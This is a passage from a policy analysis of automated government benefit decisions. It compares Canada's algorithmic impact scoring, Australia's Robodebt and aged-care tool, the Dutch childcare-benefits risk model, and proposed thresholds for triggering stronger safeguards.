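| AI Act fundamental rights assessment | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The two impact assessments are the hardest requirements to avoid by adding staff to the decision process. They are also the ones that address a rule before the agency applies it to anyone. Their weakness is that the agency writes them itself. A data protection authority can investigate and impose fines, as the Dutch authority did over the risk model, but those fines came two years after the model's last monthly run.

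All-or-nothing recovery is not in the table because none of the five safeguards would have applied to it directly. Even with accurate data, a competent official and a complete file, a parent who could not prove the last €500 would still have to repay the whole year's benefit. A data protection authority has no power to change how much benefit the law allows.

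## How Canada's impact levels would rate the two systems

The Canadian federal government grades its automated decision systems by impact, whereas the European individual-effect test only separates decisions that affect a person significantly enough from those that do not. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires departments to answer a questionnaire about each system, and the score places the system on one of four levels. Safeguards become stricter as the level rises, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The directive is an internal government policy, not a statute, maintained by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments.

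### Who has to comply

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to systems these institutions developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones they have significantly changed, for example by extending them to a new group of people. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning. It also applies when software only supports an official who makes the final decision.

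The directive would clearly cover the Dutch risk model, because the guide lists generating a score about a client as an example. It would not cover all-or-nothing recovery, because officials applied that by hand. However, the Canada Revenue Agency would not have to comply if it ran a copy of the Dutch model, because the law that established the agency excludes it from the directive.

Whether Robodebt would be covered is more arguable. The guide exempts software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward criteria set out in law, such as a minimum age. Robodebt would not have qualified for the exemption, because no law set out the formula for wages and the software replaced an officer's judgement about whether the evidence proved a debt. But officials who believed that averaging was lawful could have called Robodebt a calculation, and at least at first, they would have decided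 for themselves whether the exemption applied.

### The four levels

The score bands below come from the current (May 2026) version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The typical effects come from the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of a decision | Final decision |
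|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make it |

The 2023 directive required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat's proposed revision, kept this rule. In both texts, a Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Outside experts must review systems from Level II upwards. Duties at every level include consulting lawyers at the concept stage and monitoring whether the results comply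 with the law.

The impact level depends on more than severity, duration and reversibility, though the table suggests that these three determine it. Officials rate how severely a decision could affect people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, then say how long the effects could last and whether they can be reversed. The tool adds the points for these answers to points for many other factors, such as who built the system and where the data come from.

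### How the answers become a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A system's total is called its raw impact score. If the percentages are rounded to whole numbers, a system needs 44 points for Level II, 86 for Level III and 128 for Level IV.

The questions about impact carry at most 52 points, or 31 per cent of the total, so a system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other points would be rated Level II. The questions about the system, its algorithm and its data together carry 87 points. This weighting makes sense if complicated technology and sensitive data make errors more likely, but it lowers the score of a simple rule that does a lot of harm.

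Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover precautions such as audit trails, privacy safeguards and ways to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points (62 or more) may deduct 15 per cent from its raw impact score. With this deduction, a system with a raw score of 95 (56 per cent, Level III) would drop to 80.75 (48 per cent, Level II). The department would then no longer need a person to make the final decision, even though the decision's effect on people is the same. Any system with a raw score between 86 and 100 could drop a level in this way.

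### A proportion, but no headcount

None of the questions is about how many people a system will affect. The closest one, in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), is about the proportion of clients to whom the department will apply the system. The answers range from "0 to 25%" to "100%", or "unknown".

A proportion is a poor measure of how many people a system affects. An agency that used software to review 400,000 of its five million recipients would choose the lowest band, while a small programme that used it for all 200 of its recipients would choose the highest. The question probably has little effect on the score. The text doesn't list the points for individual answers, but the 20 questions on impact are worth an average of 2.6 points each, or about 1.5 per cent of the maximum.

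The Secretariat suggests reviewing the assessment more often when volumes are high or a system affects many clients, and departments must update it when a system's scope changes. Under the Canadian rules, the rapid expansion of Robodebt's online system in 2016 should probably have prompted a new assessment. But officials could have given the same answers as before and arrived at the same impact level.

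### Robodebt, rated twice

The ratings below are unofficial illustrations based on assumed scoring rules. In every area except type of decision, a system gets a quarter of the maximum points if the risk is low, half if it is medium and three-quarters if it is high. Type of decision has eight categories and a maximum of eight points, so a system gets one point for each category that applies. Both systems fall into two of these categories, economic interests and social assistance.

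The first rating uses the department's assumptions in 2015:

- **Project: low.** Officials believed, or at least told Cabinet, that the scheme needed no new legislation.
- **System: low.** The department ran the software itself.
- **Algorithm: low.** It used simple arithmetic, did not learn, and took no account of characteristics such as ethnicity.
- **Impact: low.** The debts were modest on average, recipients could correct the figures, and the government could refund a mistake.
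- **Data: medium.** The software combined personal data from two agencies, but the data were structured and government bodies held them.

The second rating changes only the impact, from low to high. Most people in the pilots had not answered the first letter, so the department could expect many wrong debts to go uncorrected, and it could not refund money it never learned it had wrongly collected.

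| Area and maximum points | Robodebt, 2015 assumptions | Robodebt, after the pilots | Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project (22) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| System (17) | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Algorithm (15) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| Type of decision (8) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Impact (52) | 13 | 39 | 26 |
| Data (55) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 41.25 |
| Total (169) | 56 | 82 | 95.75 |
| Share of maximum | 33% | 49% | 57% |
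| Illustrative level | II | II | III |

On these assumptions, the pilots add 26 points but leave Robodebt on Level II, so software could still have made the final decision. Four more points would have raised it to Level III. They could have come from the answers to two questions about the project, which ask whether the plan requires new policy or legal authority and whether it is in an area of frequent litigation or intense public scrutiny. If officials had taken the policy advice of November 2014 seriously and the project's risk had risen to medium, the total would have been 87.5 points, or 52 per cent, which is Level III. Whether a human had to make the decision would then have depended on much the same legal question that officials got wrong in their Cabinet checklist.

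Officials filling in the questionnaire must rate how badly it could affect someone to be "wrongfully included or overlooked", but not how often the system is wrong. The department's most worrying evidence, the 95 per cent mismatch between averaged and manually calculated debts, would therefore have been hard to include. Officials must also say whether they have measures to ensure that personal information is accurate. The department could have pointed to the tax office's records and answered yes, since the yearly totals were often correct and the error came from dividing them.

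The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know the answer to a question. This seems backwards, because an agency that had not modelled its errors, as the Australian department said of itself in 2017, could get a lower score than one that had tested its method and found a problem.

Level II would still have given Robodebt's recipients some protection. Before launch, the department would have had to consult at least one outside expert and publish the review or a plain-language summary. A social security academic would probably have noticed the conflict between yearly averages and fortnightly entitlement, as Whiteford did in 2017. Such a review might have done more good than an officer approving 20,000 debts a week. But the directive would have allowed the department to choose a software specialist instead.

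### The Dutch model gets the higher level

The Dutch model scores higher than Robodebt mainly because of its technology. Its algorithm is high-risk because it learned from past cases, it used nationality, and officials could not see why it had selected someone. Its data are high-risk because they combined sensitive personal details with training examples that may have been biased. The project's risk is medium because benefit fraud had drawn intense public attention. The impact is also medium, assuming the model only chose whom to check, which could delay payment but did not decide the outcome.

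All-or-nothing recovery arguably made a check far more dangerous than this rating reflects. A high rating for impact would bring the total to 108.75 points, or 64 per cent, which is still Level III. The level therefore does not depend on how much of the recovery rule's harm an assessor attributes to the model.

Level III's main safeguard, a final decision by a human, would have changed little in the Dutch system, where officials already made the final decision. The illustrative ratings don't require this safeguard for Robodebt, which lacked it. Robodebt's score is close enough to the boundary that the official points could easily change that result, but a fixed rule that is easy to explain would still earn few points for its algorithm, however much it harms people.

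Other parts of the Canadian process would have been more useful to Dutch parents. The tax authority would have had to state publicly whether the model used protected characteristics and whether any other indicators could be proxies for them. An honest answer could have exposed the use of nationality before the model ran. But the tax authority had wrongly denied using nationality to the data protection authority in 2017, and its staff might well have denied it in a questionnaire too.

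Under the revision proposed in 2024, parents who lost their benefit would also have received an explanation of the main factors behind the system's output and how officials had used it. To write that explanation, officials would have needed to be told the reasons for the score.

### What departments write about their own systems

Real assessments show how officials handle these questions. Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for unemployment benefits, built a machine-learning model for a backlog of claims that might need recalculating. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise someone's benefit, lower it or make no difference. The department can then close the cases where it expects no change. About 300,000 cases arise each year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

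Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave the model 30 points and placed it at Level I. Officials answered that the clients were not particularly vulnerable, although these were people claiming unemployment benefits. They rated the effects on rights, dignity, health and economic interests as little or none. They justified the ratings for rights and dignity with the same paragraph, which said the model would reduce the backlog and free officers for more important work. The paragraph describes a benefit to the department and to other claimants but does not explain what happens to someone whose case the model wrongly closes.

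The department had been more specific in an earlier set of *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a similar one-off model. If that model missed someone who was entitled to more, the person would lose C$300 in the median case and C$900 on average. Officials considered these amounts too small to have a significant impact. That is reasonable for a single claim, though the loss might be significant to someone who is unemployed. But if the newer model wrongly closed 1 per cent of 300,000 cases a year, at the same average loss, 3,000 people would lose a total of C$2.7 million a year, and the rating for economic interests would still be "little to no impact".

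The two assessments also show how much a model's level depends on the version of the questionnaire. The earlier model scored 27 points and was rated Level II, while the later one scored 30 and was rated Level I. The Secretariat had changed the questionnaire in between, and presumably the maximum score with it. At Level I, the later model needed no outside review and no public notice that software was involved.

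The department planned one precaution that the Dutch tax authority lacked. Its staff check a random selection of the cases in which the model predicts no change. This can reveal errors that no claimant would notice, and it lets the department estimate an error rate, even though the questionnaire has no place for one.

There is little independent evidence on whether departments comply with the directive. A World Privacy Forum report (2024) describes how the questions and scoring have developed but does not audit compliance. Published assessments show that some departments complete the questionnaire, and outsiders can criticise the answers, which nobody could do with Robodebt before its launch. They cannot show how many systems are running without an assessment. The Secretariat itself oversees compliance, and in its 2024 proposals it planned to publish an annual summary of what departments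 report. A proper audit would have to start from the software departments use, look for the matching assessments, and test the answers against case files.

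## Australia's attempts since Robodebt to regulate automated decisions

Canada's directive has no Australian counterpart covering software that follows fixed rules, the kind that produced Robodebt. In 2023 the government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, which asked it only to consider creating a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary of the responses in August 2025. In September 2026 it was still consulting on the framework.

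The existing rules are scattered. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department paper that opened the consultation, identifies 46 Acts that allow agencies to use software for decisions. Some only give permission, while newer ones tend to add safeguards. Social security law has contained such a permission since 2001, years before Robodebt began. Robodebt's problem was that the department running it had no authority to treat averaged income as proof of a debt, and a framework that only tidied up the permissions would not have changed that.

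### What the consultation proposed

The department set out options rather than draft rules. It asked whether safeguards should depend on risk, but did not propose risk levels like Canada's. It suggested, for example, that access to a human officer and rights of review could apply to riskier uses such as discretionary decisions. Agencies might also have to assess legal, privacy and human rights risks before launching a system, perhaps by adapting the risk assessments they already do.

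None of the options would take effect once a set number of people were affected. Officials mostly treated high volume as a reason to automate decisions and to limit notices, since people who receive one for every routine decision may stop paying attention. They also acknowledged that Robodebt had caused considerable harm before reviews and court cases could stop it, and they expected assessments before launch to make large-scale harm less likely.

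The paper was more useful on what should count as automation. Australian courts generally treat only a final, operative step as a "decision", so rules covering only decisions could leave out software like the Dutch risk model. Officials therefore considered extending the framework to "administrative action", which includes using a power to investigate someone. They also suggested that software that strongly influences a decision might need the same safeguards as software that makes it.

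The paper included three ways to involve a person:

- The software refers cases that do not fit its rules to an officer.
- The software makes only favourable decisions, and an officer considers any that might go against the person.
- An officer can replace the software's decision with another one.

The second option would have mattered most for Robodebt, because every debt was a decision against the recipient. An officer would have had to consider each one, and the department had far too few staff to do this properly. Officials objected that such referrals would add cost and delay where the law leaves no discretion and the officer could only repeat the result. That objection is fair for a rule such as a minimum age, but Robodebt's designers could have made the same argument, since they treated income averaging as a calculation.

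The power to replace a decision could also be wide or narrow. It might cover only clear errors, only changes in the person's favour, or any result an officer considered undesirable where the law allowed more than one. Most existing laws do not oblige an agency to replace a decision even after finding an error. The department suggested a duty to consider doing so, which would help the person whose case had exposed the error. The paper also proposed regular internal and external audits, which would be needed to find everyone else affected by the same error.

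Agencies might have to tell people in writing, either before a decision or with it, that software was involved. They might also have to publish their business rules, except where this would help fraudsters or reveal trade secrets.

*Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), by the Attorney-General's Department, reports that the department received 41 submissions and held eight roundtables, but only 20 people answered its survey. Eighteen respondents considered it very important to be able to ask for a review, and 17 said the same about having a human able to fix an error. Ten wanted stricter rules for software than for officials, and eight wanted the same rules for both. The survey was too small to represent the public, although the submissions raised similar concerns about explanations and review.

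### The government's reasons and the rules in the meantime

The department argues for automation partly because benefit law is hard for people to apply. Parliament amends it often, different versions can apply to different periods, and staff leave before they have learned it. Well-designed software can apply the current rule to everyone, treat similar cases alike and answer almost at once. Australia already automates some business name registrations and airport passport checks, where a long wait for an officer would have no benefit.

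These are good reasons to automate a correct rule, but Robodebt consistently applied an incorrect one, making the same mistake for everyone whose income was uneven.

In its March 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry into AI, the Australian Government (2026) described the planned framework as an "enabling environment" for safe automation. It wanted one set of safeguards that would cover all kinds of technology and fit its privacy and AI reforms. A practical difficulty is that a general law would have to work with existing laws that differ, for example, on when a corrected decision takes effect. Some of these laws also have complicated rules on backdating.

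That justifies some care, but the government has had the Royal Commission's report since July 2023. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that three years later, the government made the framework one of its five AI safety priorities. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said consultations were continuing so that the result would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

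Some narrower rules will take effect sooner. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they largely automate and what personal information they use to make them. Robodebt recipients who read such a policy would have learned that software was involved, but not how it had calculated their debts. In September 2023 the government agreed to let people request a meaningful explanation of such decisions, but by March 2026 it was "considering" the proposal as part of the framework.

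The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, has also changed its advice to agencies. In earlier guidance, the Office (2025) noted that parliamentary committees generally expect an Act itself to identify which decisions software may make. It advised agencies to consider excluding some functions, such as reviewing other decisions, and described a duty of transparency as good practice. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026), new provisions are expected to include transparency requirements and safeguards. Agencies must also consider whether someone can appeal against a decision that an officer has substituted for the software's. The guidance covers the drafting of laws, so it does little about the 46 Acts already in force.

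Agencies are less open in practice than these expectations suggest. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies that were allowed to automate decisions. Only four disclosed doing so. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none of the 23 had published guidelines or policies on its use. Some of the others may not have automated any decisions, but outsiders could not tell which.

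### What Kate Chaney's bill would require

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to put a general framework for automated decisions into law. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper that led to the bill, argues that existing safeguards leave out most government automation. The government's mandatory AI policy requires agencies to assess AI systems and name officials accountable for them, but it does not apply to fixed rules. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions covers fixed rules, but agencies don't have to follow it. The mandatory policy would therefore still not cover Robodebt's division by 26, and neither would the EU's AI Act.

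The Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 would cover "significant" automated administrative action by federal bodies, according to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (2026). The bill would prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, prevent software from making discretionary judgements. It would not itself permit any automation, so an agency would still need authority under another law.

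An agency would have to assess the risks before automating an action, however many people the system would affect. This is an advantage over a scale threshold because a pilot would need an assessment too. But the summary lists no requirement for a new assessment when a programme expands. An assessment written for the first 1,000 people in Robodebt's online system might have covered little of the rapid expansion that followed.

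The strongest controls would apply to high-risk uses. In the policy paper, Chaney gives three examples: decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, such as cancelling a benefit; very complex decisions; and systems with minimal human oversight. Robodebt would probably fit the first and third. None of the examples concerns the number of people affected, although the paper says government decisions are made "at population scale". The third example also gives agencies a reason to add nominal reviewers, since doing so might make a system look less risky.

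For high-risk uses, a person would have to be able to override the software. The policy paper had also proposed that an official must check the decision and that an outside reviewer must be able to make it afresh without using the software again. The difference matters for people who do not respond. An officer with the power to override could have cancelled Deanna Amato's debt when she complained, but she did not know about it until the department had taken her tax refund. With a mandatory check, an official would at least have seen her file before then.

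The bill would create a public register of automated systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit them. The register could have been especially valuable in 2016 if it had explained how the department calculated income. Chaney's case for the audits is less convincing. The policy paper attributes the failure to stop Robodebt to a lack of proper independent oversight, but the Ombudsman did investigate in 2017, and its report did not address whether the scheme was legal. An auditor needs access to the evidence and must also be willing to pursue legal questions.

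The table compares the main proposals with current practice.

| | Current practice | Options in the 2024 consultation | Chaney's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before launch | Mandatory for AI, but not for fixed rules | Possible for all automated systems | Mandatory for significant automated action |
| Telling the person | No general duty | Written notice, with possible exceptions | Notice and a meaningful explanation |
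| A person who can change the result | Depends on the law in question | Referral to an officer, or a power to replace the decision | Override for high-risk uses |
| Outside scrutiny | The Ombudsman can investigate | Regular external audits | Audits by the Ombudsman and a public register |
| Trigger based on the number of people | None | None | None listed |

The bill seems unlikely to pass. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), a summary of press coverage on the MP's website, says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. Chaney replied that the bill was an example of how this could be done.

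### The aged-care score that assessors cannot change

Chaney's main example is the Integrated Assessment Tool, which became mandatory in November 2025 for deciding how much aged-care funding older Australians receive. An assessor examines the person and enters the findings, then an algorithm assigns a funding class. For Support at Home, the home-care programme, a second algorithm sets the person's priority. The tool follows fixed rules, according to the national audit office's page *Aged care single assessment system*.

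Assessors cannot override the tool's result, even if they think it is clinically wrong. Someone who asks for a review may wait up to 90 days, and Chaney's policy paper reports that the reviewer can only reassess the person and enter the new information into the same tool. If a man's health has worsened since his last assessment but the tool puts him in a lower funding class, a second assessor who enters the same answers as the first will get the same class, and neither assessor can change it.

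A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review since the tool's introduction. Aged Care Guide lists some of the outcomes: reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Of the 224 decisions that reviewers affirmed or changed, they changed 59 per cent. This is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a problem. A changed result may also mean that the second assessor entered different answers, rather than that anyone corrected the algorithm.

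The tool combines 11 separate tests, and a commentary in Aged Care Insite warns that their errors compound. If each test were independently right 95 per cent of the time, all 11 would be right about 57 per cent of the time (0.95¹¹). The effect on funding would be smaller, since many errors would not move someone into another class and some would cancel out. The commentary's more serious concern is that the algorithm could set funding systematically lower than experts would, in which case the errors would not cancel out.

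The department argues that funding is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and fairly. This argument has some merit, because about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and if assessors could freely award more money, people with similar needs might receive different amounts depending on who visited them. But the department could let assessors override the result if they gave written reasons. It could then compare assessors' decisions, and if most assessors raised the funding for people with dementia, for example, that would be evidence of a fault in the rule.

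The Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation of the tool on 26 October 2026, concluding that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman also found the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

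The final algorithm may not have been tested in practice before it began to set people's funding. Aged Care Guide reports that officials told a Senate hearing the algorithm had never been trialled before its rollout. This seems to conflict with the department's account to the Ombudsman, which described 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments. But the trials tested the tool's questions, and the assessments had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman noted that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman did not check whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

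The Senate has passed a bill, introduced by the opposition's Anne Ruston, requiring the aged care assessment tool to support assessors' professional judgement, not replace it. As of July 2026, the lower house had not approved it. The government then offered a narrower remedy, which Kate Chaney criticised in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) for covering only "clearly incorrect" cases. The Ombudsman recommended letting officials replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, but the department only "noted" this. The department expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In late November, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care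 Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

### Discretion by computer in disability support

The government has meanwhile sought wider powers to automate decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. Its 2026 bill, subtitled "Securing the NDIS for Future Generations", would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations". The explanatory memorandum defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Software could therefore decide questions that, under the law, an official would normally decide by weighing someone's circumstances.

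Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would also make an automated decision harder to review. A June commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) made a similar point and contrasted the bill with one limited to simple decisions that involve no discretion. Under the planned assessments, according to the policy paper, the Administrative Review Tribunal could order a new assessment, but the agency would put the answers back into the same software. If so, tribunal members would have less power over an individual case than Carney had as a member in 2017.

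By September, press coverage that Chaney summarised referred to changes to the scheme that "will require" people to rely on automated processes for some entitlements. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Chaney told parliament the government was introducing tools to decide both eligibility and the level of support. Neither account gives the final wording on evaluative determinations, and that wording matters more than whether the tools use AI. Chaney's bill would generally forbid software to exercise discretion, but it allows exceptions, and parliament can create more in later Acts.

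### A small number of severe decisions

Automation has also gone wrong when parliament gave officials more discretion but the software did not change. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on jobseekers whose payments the government had cancelled for not meeting obligations such as attending appointments. Since April 2022 the law had let officials decide whether cancellation was appropriate. The automated process kept cancelling payments without that decision until July 2024, affecting 964 people.

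Robodebt affected about 450 times as many people as these cancellations. But someone who loses a whole benefit payment may be unable to buy food or pay rent that week, whereas people with Robodebt debts could sometimes repay in instalments. A limit of 10,000 automated notices a year would not have covered the cancellations. The law already required an official to consider each one, but the agencies needed someone to check that the software had changed when the law did. The 2024 consultation paper also proposed such a check.

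### Why review rights do not repair the rule

Most of the Australian proposals would give individuals a better chance of changing decisions made about them. Terry Carney, the law professor whose 2017 tribunal ruling found income averaging unlawful, argues that individual review rights do not fix systemic faults. Robodebt is strong evidence for this, since the department kept using the method after Carney's ruling. A review also starts only if the affected person knows about the decision, suspects an error and has the energy to pursue it.

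The jobseekers' cancellations had a single cause, so 964 separate appeals would have been an inefficient way to find it. In aged care, reviews that use the same algorithm cannot correct a fault in it.

Reviews of individual cases can still reveal a wider fault that the agency has missed or ignored. Tribunal decisions eventually led Social Services to seek outside legal advice, and complaints about aged care led to the Ombudsman's investigation. An agency could make much better use of reviews if it had to publish how many decisions reviewers changed and why, and had to check other cases with the same features.

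Someone must then be able to change the rule. The summary of Chaney's bill lists review and audit functions for the Ombudsman but no power to suspend a system. In the aged-care case, the Ombudsman investigated the whole programme, identified the missing override and recommended changing the law, but the department could still respond by only noting the recommendation.

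## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a scale threshold should measure

In both countries, the people who could see that a rule was producing wrong debts rarely had the power to end it. The table compares the two scandals on the points that matter for a threshold.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | A calculation that the law did not allow | A harsh reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, and suspicion of whole groups |
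| Role of software | Found discrepancies, calculated debts and sent notices | Helped to choose whose papers officials checked |
| Size of debts | About A$4,070 a person on average | Tens of thousands of euros in many cases |
| Discrimination | The calculation ignored nationality, but people with irregular work fared worst | The risk model and some manual searches used nationality |
| Burden of proof | Recipients had to find old payslips | Parents had to prove a valid agreement and every payment |
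| Who could stop it | Ministers and the heads of two departments | Ministers, senior tax officials and the highest administrative court |

The source of the error matters most for the design of a safeguard. A lawyer with one Robodebt file and the Social Security Act could find the fault, as Terry Carney did in 2017. A Dutch lawyer who did the same with a childcare file before October 2019 would have found a line of court rulings in the tax authority's favour. A legal check could therefore have stopped Robodebt, but probably not the Dutch rule of all-or-nothing recovery. To question that rule, a reviewer would have had to compare the size of the debts with the mistakes behind them.

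Similar scandals elsewhere vary just as much. Bouwmeester groups the Dutch affair and Robodebt with two others. In Michigan, an automated system called MiDAS produced about 34,000 false accusations of unemployment fraud, and the state demanded as much as US$187,000 from one person. In Norway, the welfare agency wrongly required benefit recipients to stay in the country, in breach of European rules. At least 2,400 people faced wrongful repayment demands and 80 were wrongly convicted of fraud, some of whom went to prison. The Norwegian error was a misapplied law and affected far fewer people than Robodebt, so a threshold that counted only people, or only automated decisions, could easily have missed it.

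### Why volume can favour human involvement

The Dutch cabinet argued in effect that an agency handling huge numbers of payments had to work like a machine. The best argument for the opposite conclusion is in *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Citron. It starts from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court set out how judges should decide what procedure the government owes someone. They weigh the person's interest, and the errors that an extra safeguard would prevent, against the cost of that safeguard.

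Citron points out that this test goes wrong when a court applies it to one automated decision at a time. Suppose an expert charges A$100,000 to work out how a program calculates debts. No court would order this for one person who disputes A$4,070. But if the expert finds a fault that affects 25 people with debts of that size, correcting those debts covers the fee, and every further correction is almost free. A judge who looks at a single case weighs the whole cost of finding the fault against only a tiny part of the benefit.

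Hearings are different because each new case adds work. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), nine suspended students sought full hearings. Schools could have managed nine, but the Supreme Court refused to require them because schools would then have had to hold one for every later suspension. Examining a shared rule takes about the same work however many cases it covers. High volume is therefore a good reason for a person to examine the rule, but not every file.

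Citron also argues that programmers who turn law into code make policy without the public consultation American agencies must normally hold before adopting a rule. Colorado's benefits system, for example, asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. A policy can be a rule even if nobody meant to create one. An American appeals court once treated a supposedly non-binding policy as a rule because the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases. By that standard, income averaging and all-or-nothing recovery were both rules, whatever officials called them and whether or not software applied them.

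Citron and Ryan Calo note in a later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, that programmers put erroneous rules into benefit systems more often by mistake or inattention than out of malice. A safeguard that works only against dishonest officials would miss most of these errors.

Other scholars agree about the problem but would assign the duty to other institutions. Bednar (2023), in *The Public Administration of Justice*, argues that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires accurate decision-making systems as well as fair individual hearings. If Congress and the president do not give agencies the capacity for this, Bednar wants courts to change administrative law so that agencies can manage their workloads without sacrificing people's rights. This would help overloaded agencies, but courts can act only when someone brings a case, and the Dutch courts made matters worse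 for years.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, is more sceptical of safeguards that work before launch. He concludes that Australia has restored remedies for individuals but neglected systemic harm. He nevertheless thinks that risk-based frameworks misread welfare and that preventive measures are problematic for mass decisions in human services. He observes that prevention, tribunal review and the courts have all failed internationally to deal with automated welfare decisions. That record is a reason to doubt that any threshold would be enough by itself. It is a weaker reason for having no threshold, since tribunals and courts usually act after people have received repayment demands.

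### Five triggers and a pension increase

A legislature could tie stronger safeguards to several different quantities. A correct automatic pension increase is a useful test of them. Suppose parliament raises the rate and 2.5 million pensioners each receive A$20 more a fortnight, or A$520 a year. The software makes 2.5 million decisions worth A$1.3 billion a year, and nobody is worse off. Before Robodebt, officers investigated income discrepancies in 20,000 files a year. At that rate, they would need 125 years to review every pension decision.

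The Dadim investigation (CAF 11) is a test case for the opposite problem, because it severely harmed only about 302 parents. The table applies five triggers to these two cases and to the two faulty rules. The cut-offs are illustrative and are given in local currency.

| Trigger | Robodebt | All-or-nothing recovery | CAF 11 alone | Correct pension increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 claimed in one decision | Not on average | Often | Yes | No |
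| More than 10,000 people affected | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| More than 50 million claimed in total | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| More than 10 million in expected harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Warning signs | Yes, from the pilot | Yes, but court rulings obscured them | Yes, but only after payments stopped | No |

A threshold based on money per decision works well for CAF 11 because the demands were large. It works badly for Robodebt, where most individual debts probably fell below the threshold. A low threshold would include those debts, but it would require individual review of hundreds of thousands of them. A fixed sum also does not account for the recipient's means.

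The safeguard applied above a threshold matters as much as what the threshold measures. A threshold based on the number of people affected would catch both faulty rules, but it would also catch the pension increase and miss CAF 11. If reaching the threshold meant individual review, it would hold up a useful payment for 125 years and leave the Dadim parents unprotected. If it meant only checking the rule on a small sample, wrongly including the pension increase would do little harm.

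A threshold based on total money claimed handles the pension increase better, as long as it counts only what the government demands from people, not what it pays them. But it treats all claims alike. A tax office that demands A$50 million from one mining company reaches the same total as a benefits agency that demands A$1,000 from each of 50,000 unemployed people, who have less money and no tax lawyers.

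### The expected-harm formula

A better measure takes account of how often decisions are wrong:

Expected harm = people affected × error rate × average harm per error

For Robodebt, assume that a flawed debt does A$1,000 of harm on average, and borrow the Royal Commission's estimate, based on non-response in the pilot, that 60 per cent of reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. For simplicity, count each of the 866,857 planned reviews as one person:

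- Robodebt: 866,857 × 60% × A$1,000 = about A$520 million
- Robodebt with an error rate of only 10%: about A$87 million
- The correct pension increase: 2.5 million × 0% = nothing

The formula separates Robodebt from the pension increase even if the estimates are very rough. For CAF 11, if 20 per cent of an agency's clients were blameless, as the tax authority assumed, and each had to repay a total of €30,000 for three years, the expected harm is 302 × 20% × €30,000, or about €1.8 million. If a data fault made the pension system miss one pensioner in 1,000, some 2,500 people would each lose A$520 in a year, or A$1.3 million in total. The totals are similar, although the parents may lose their homes while each pensioner loses A$20 a fortnight.

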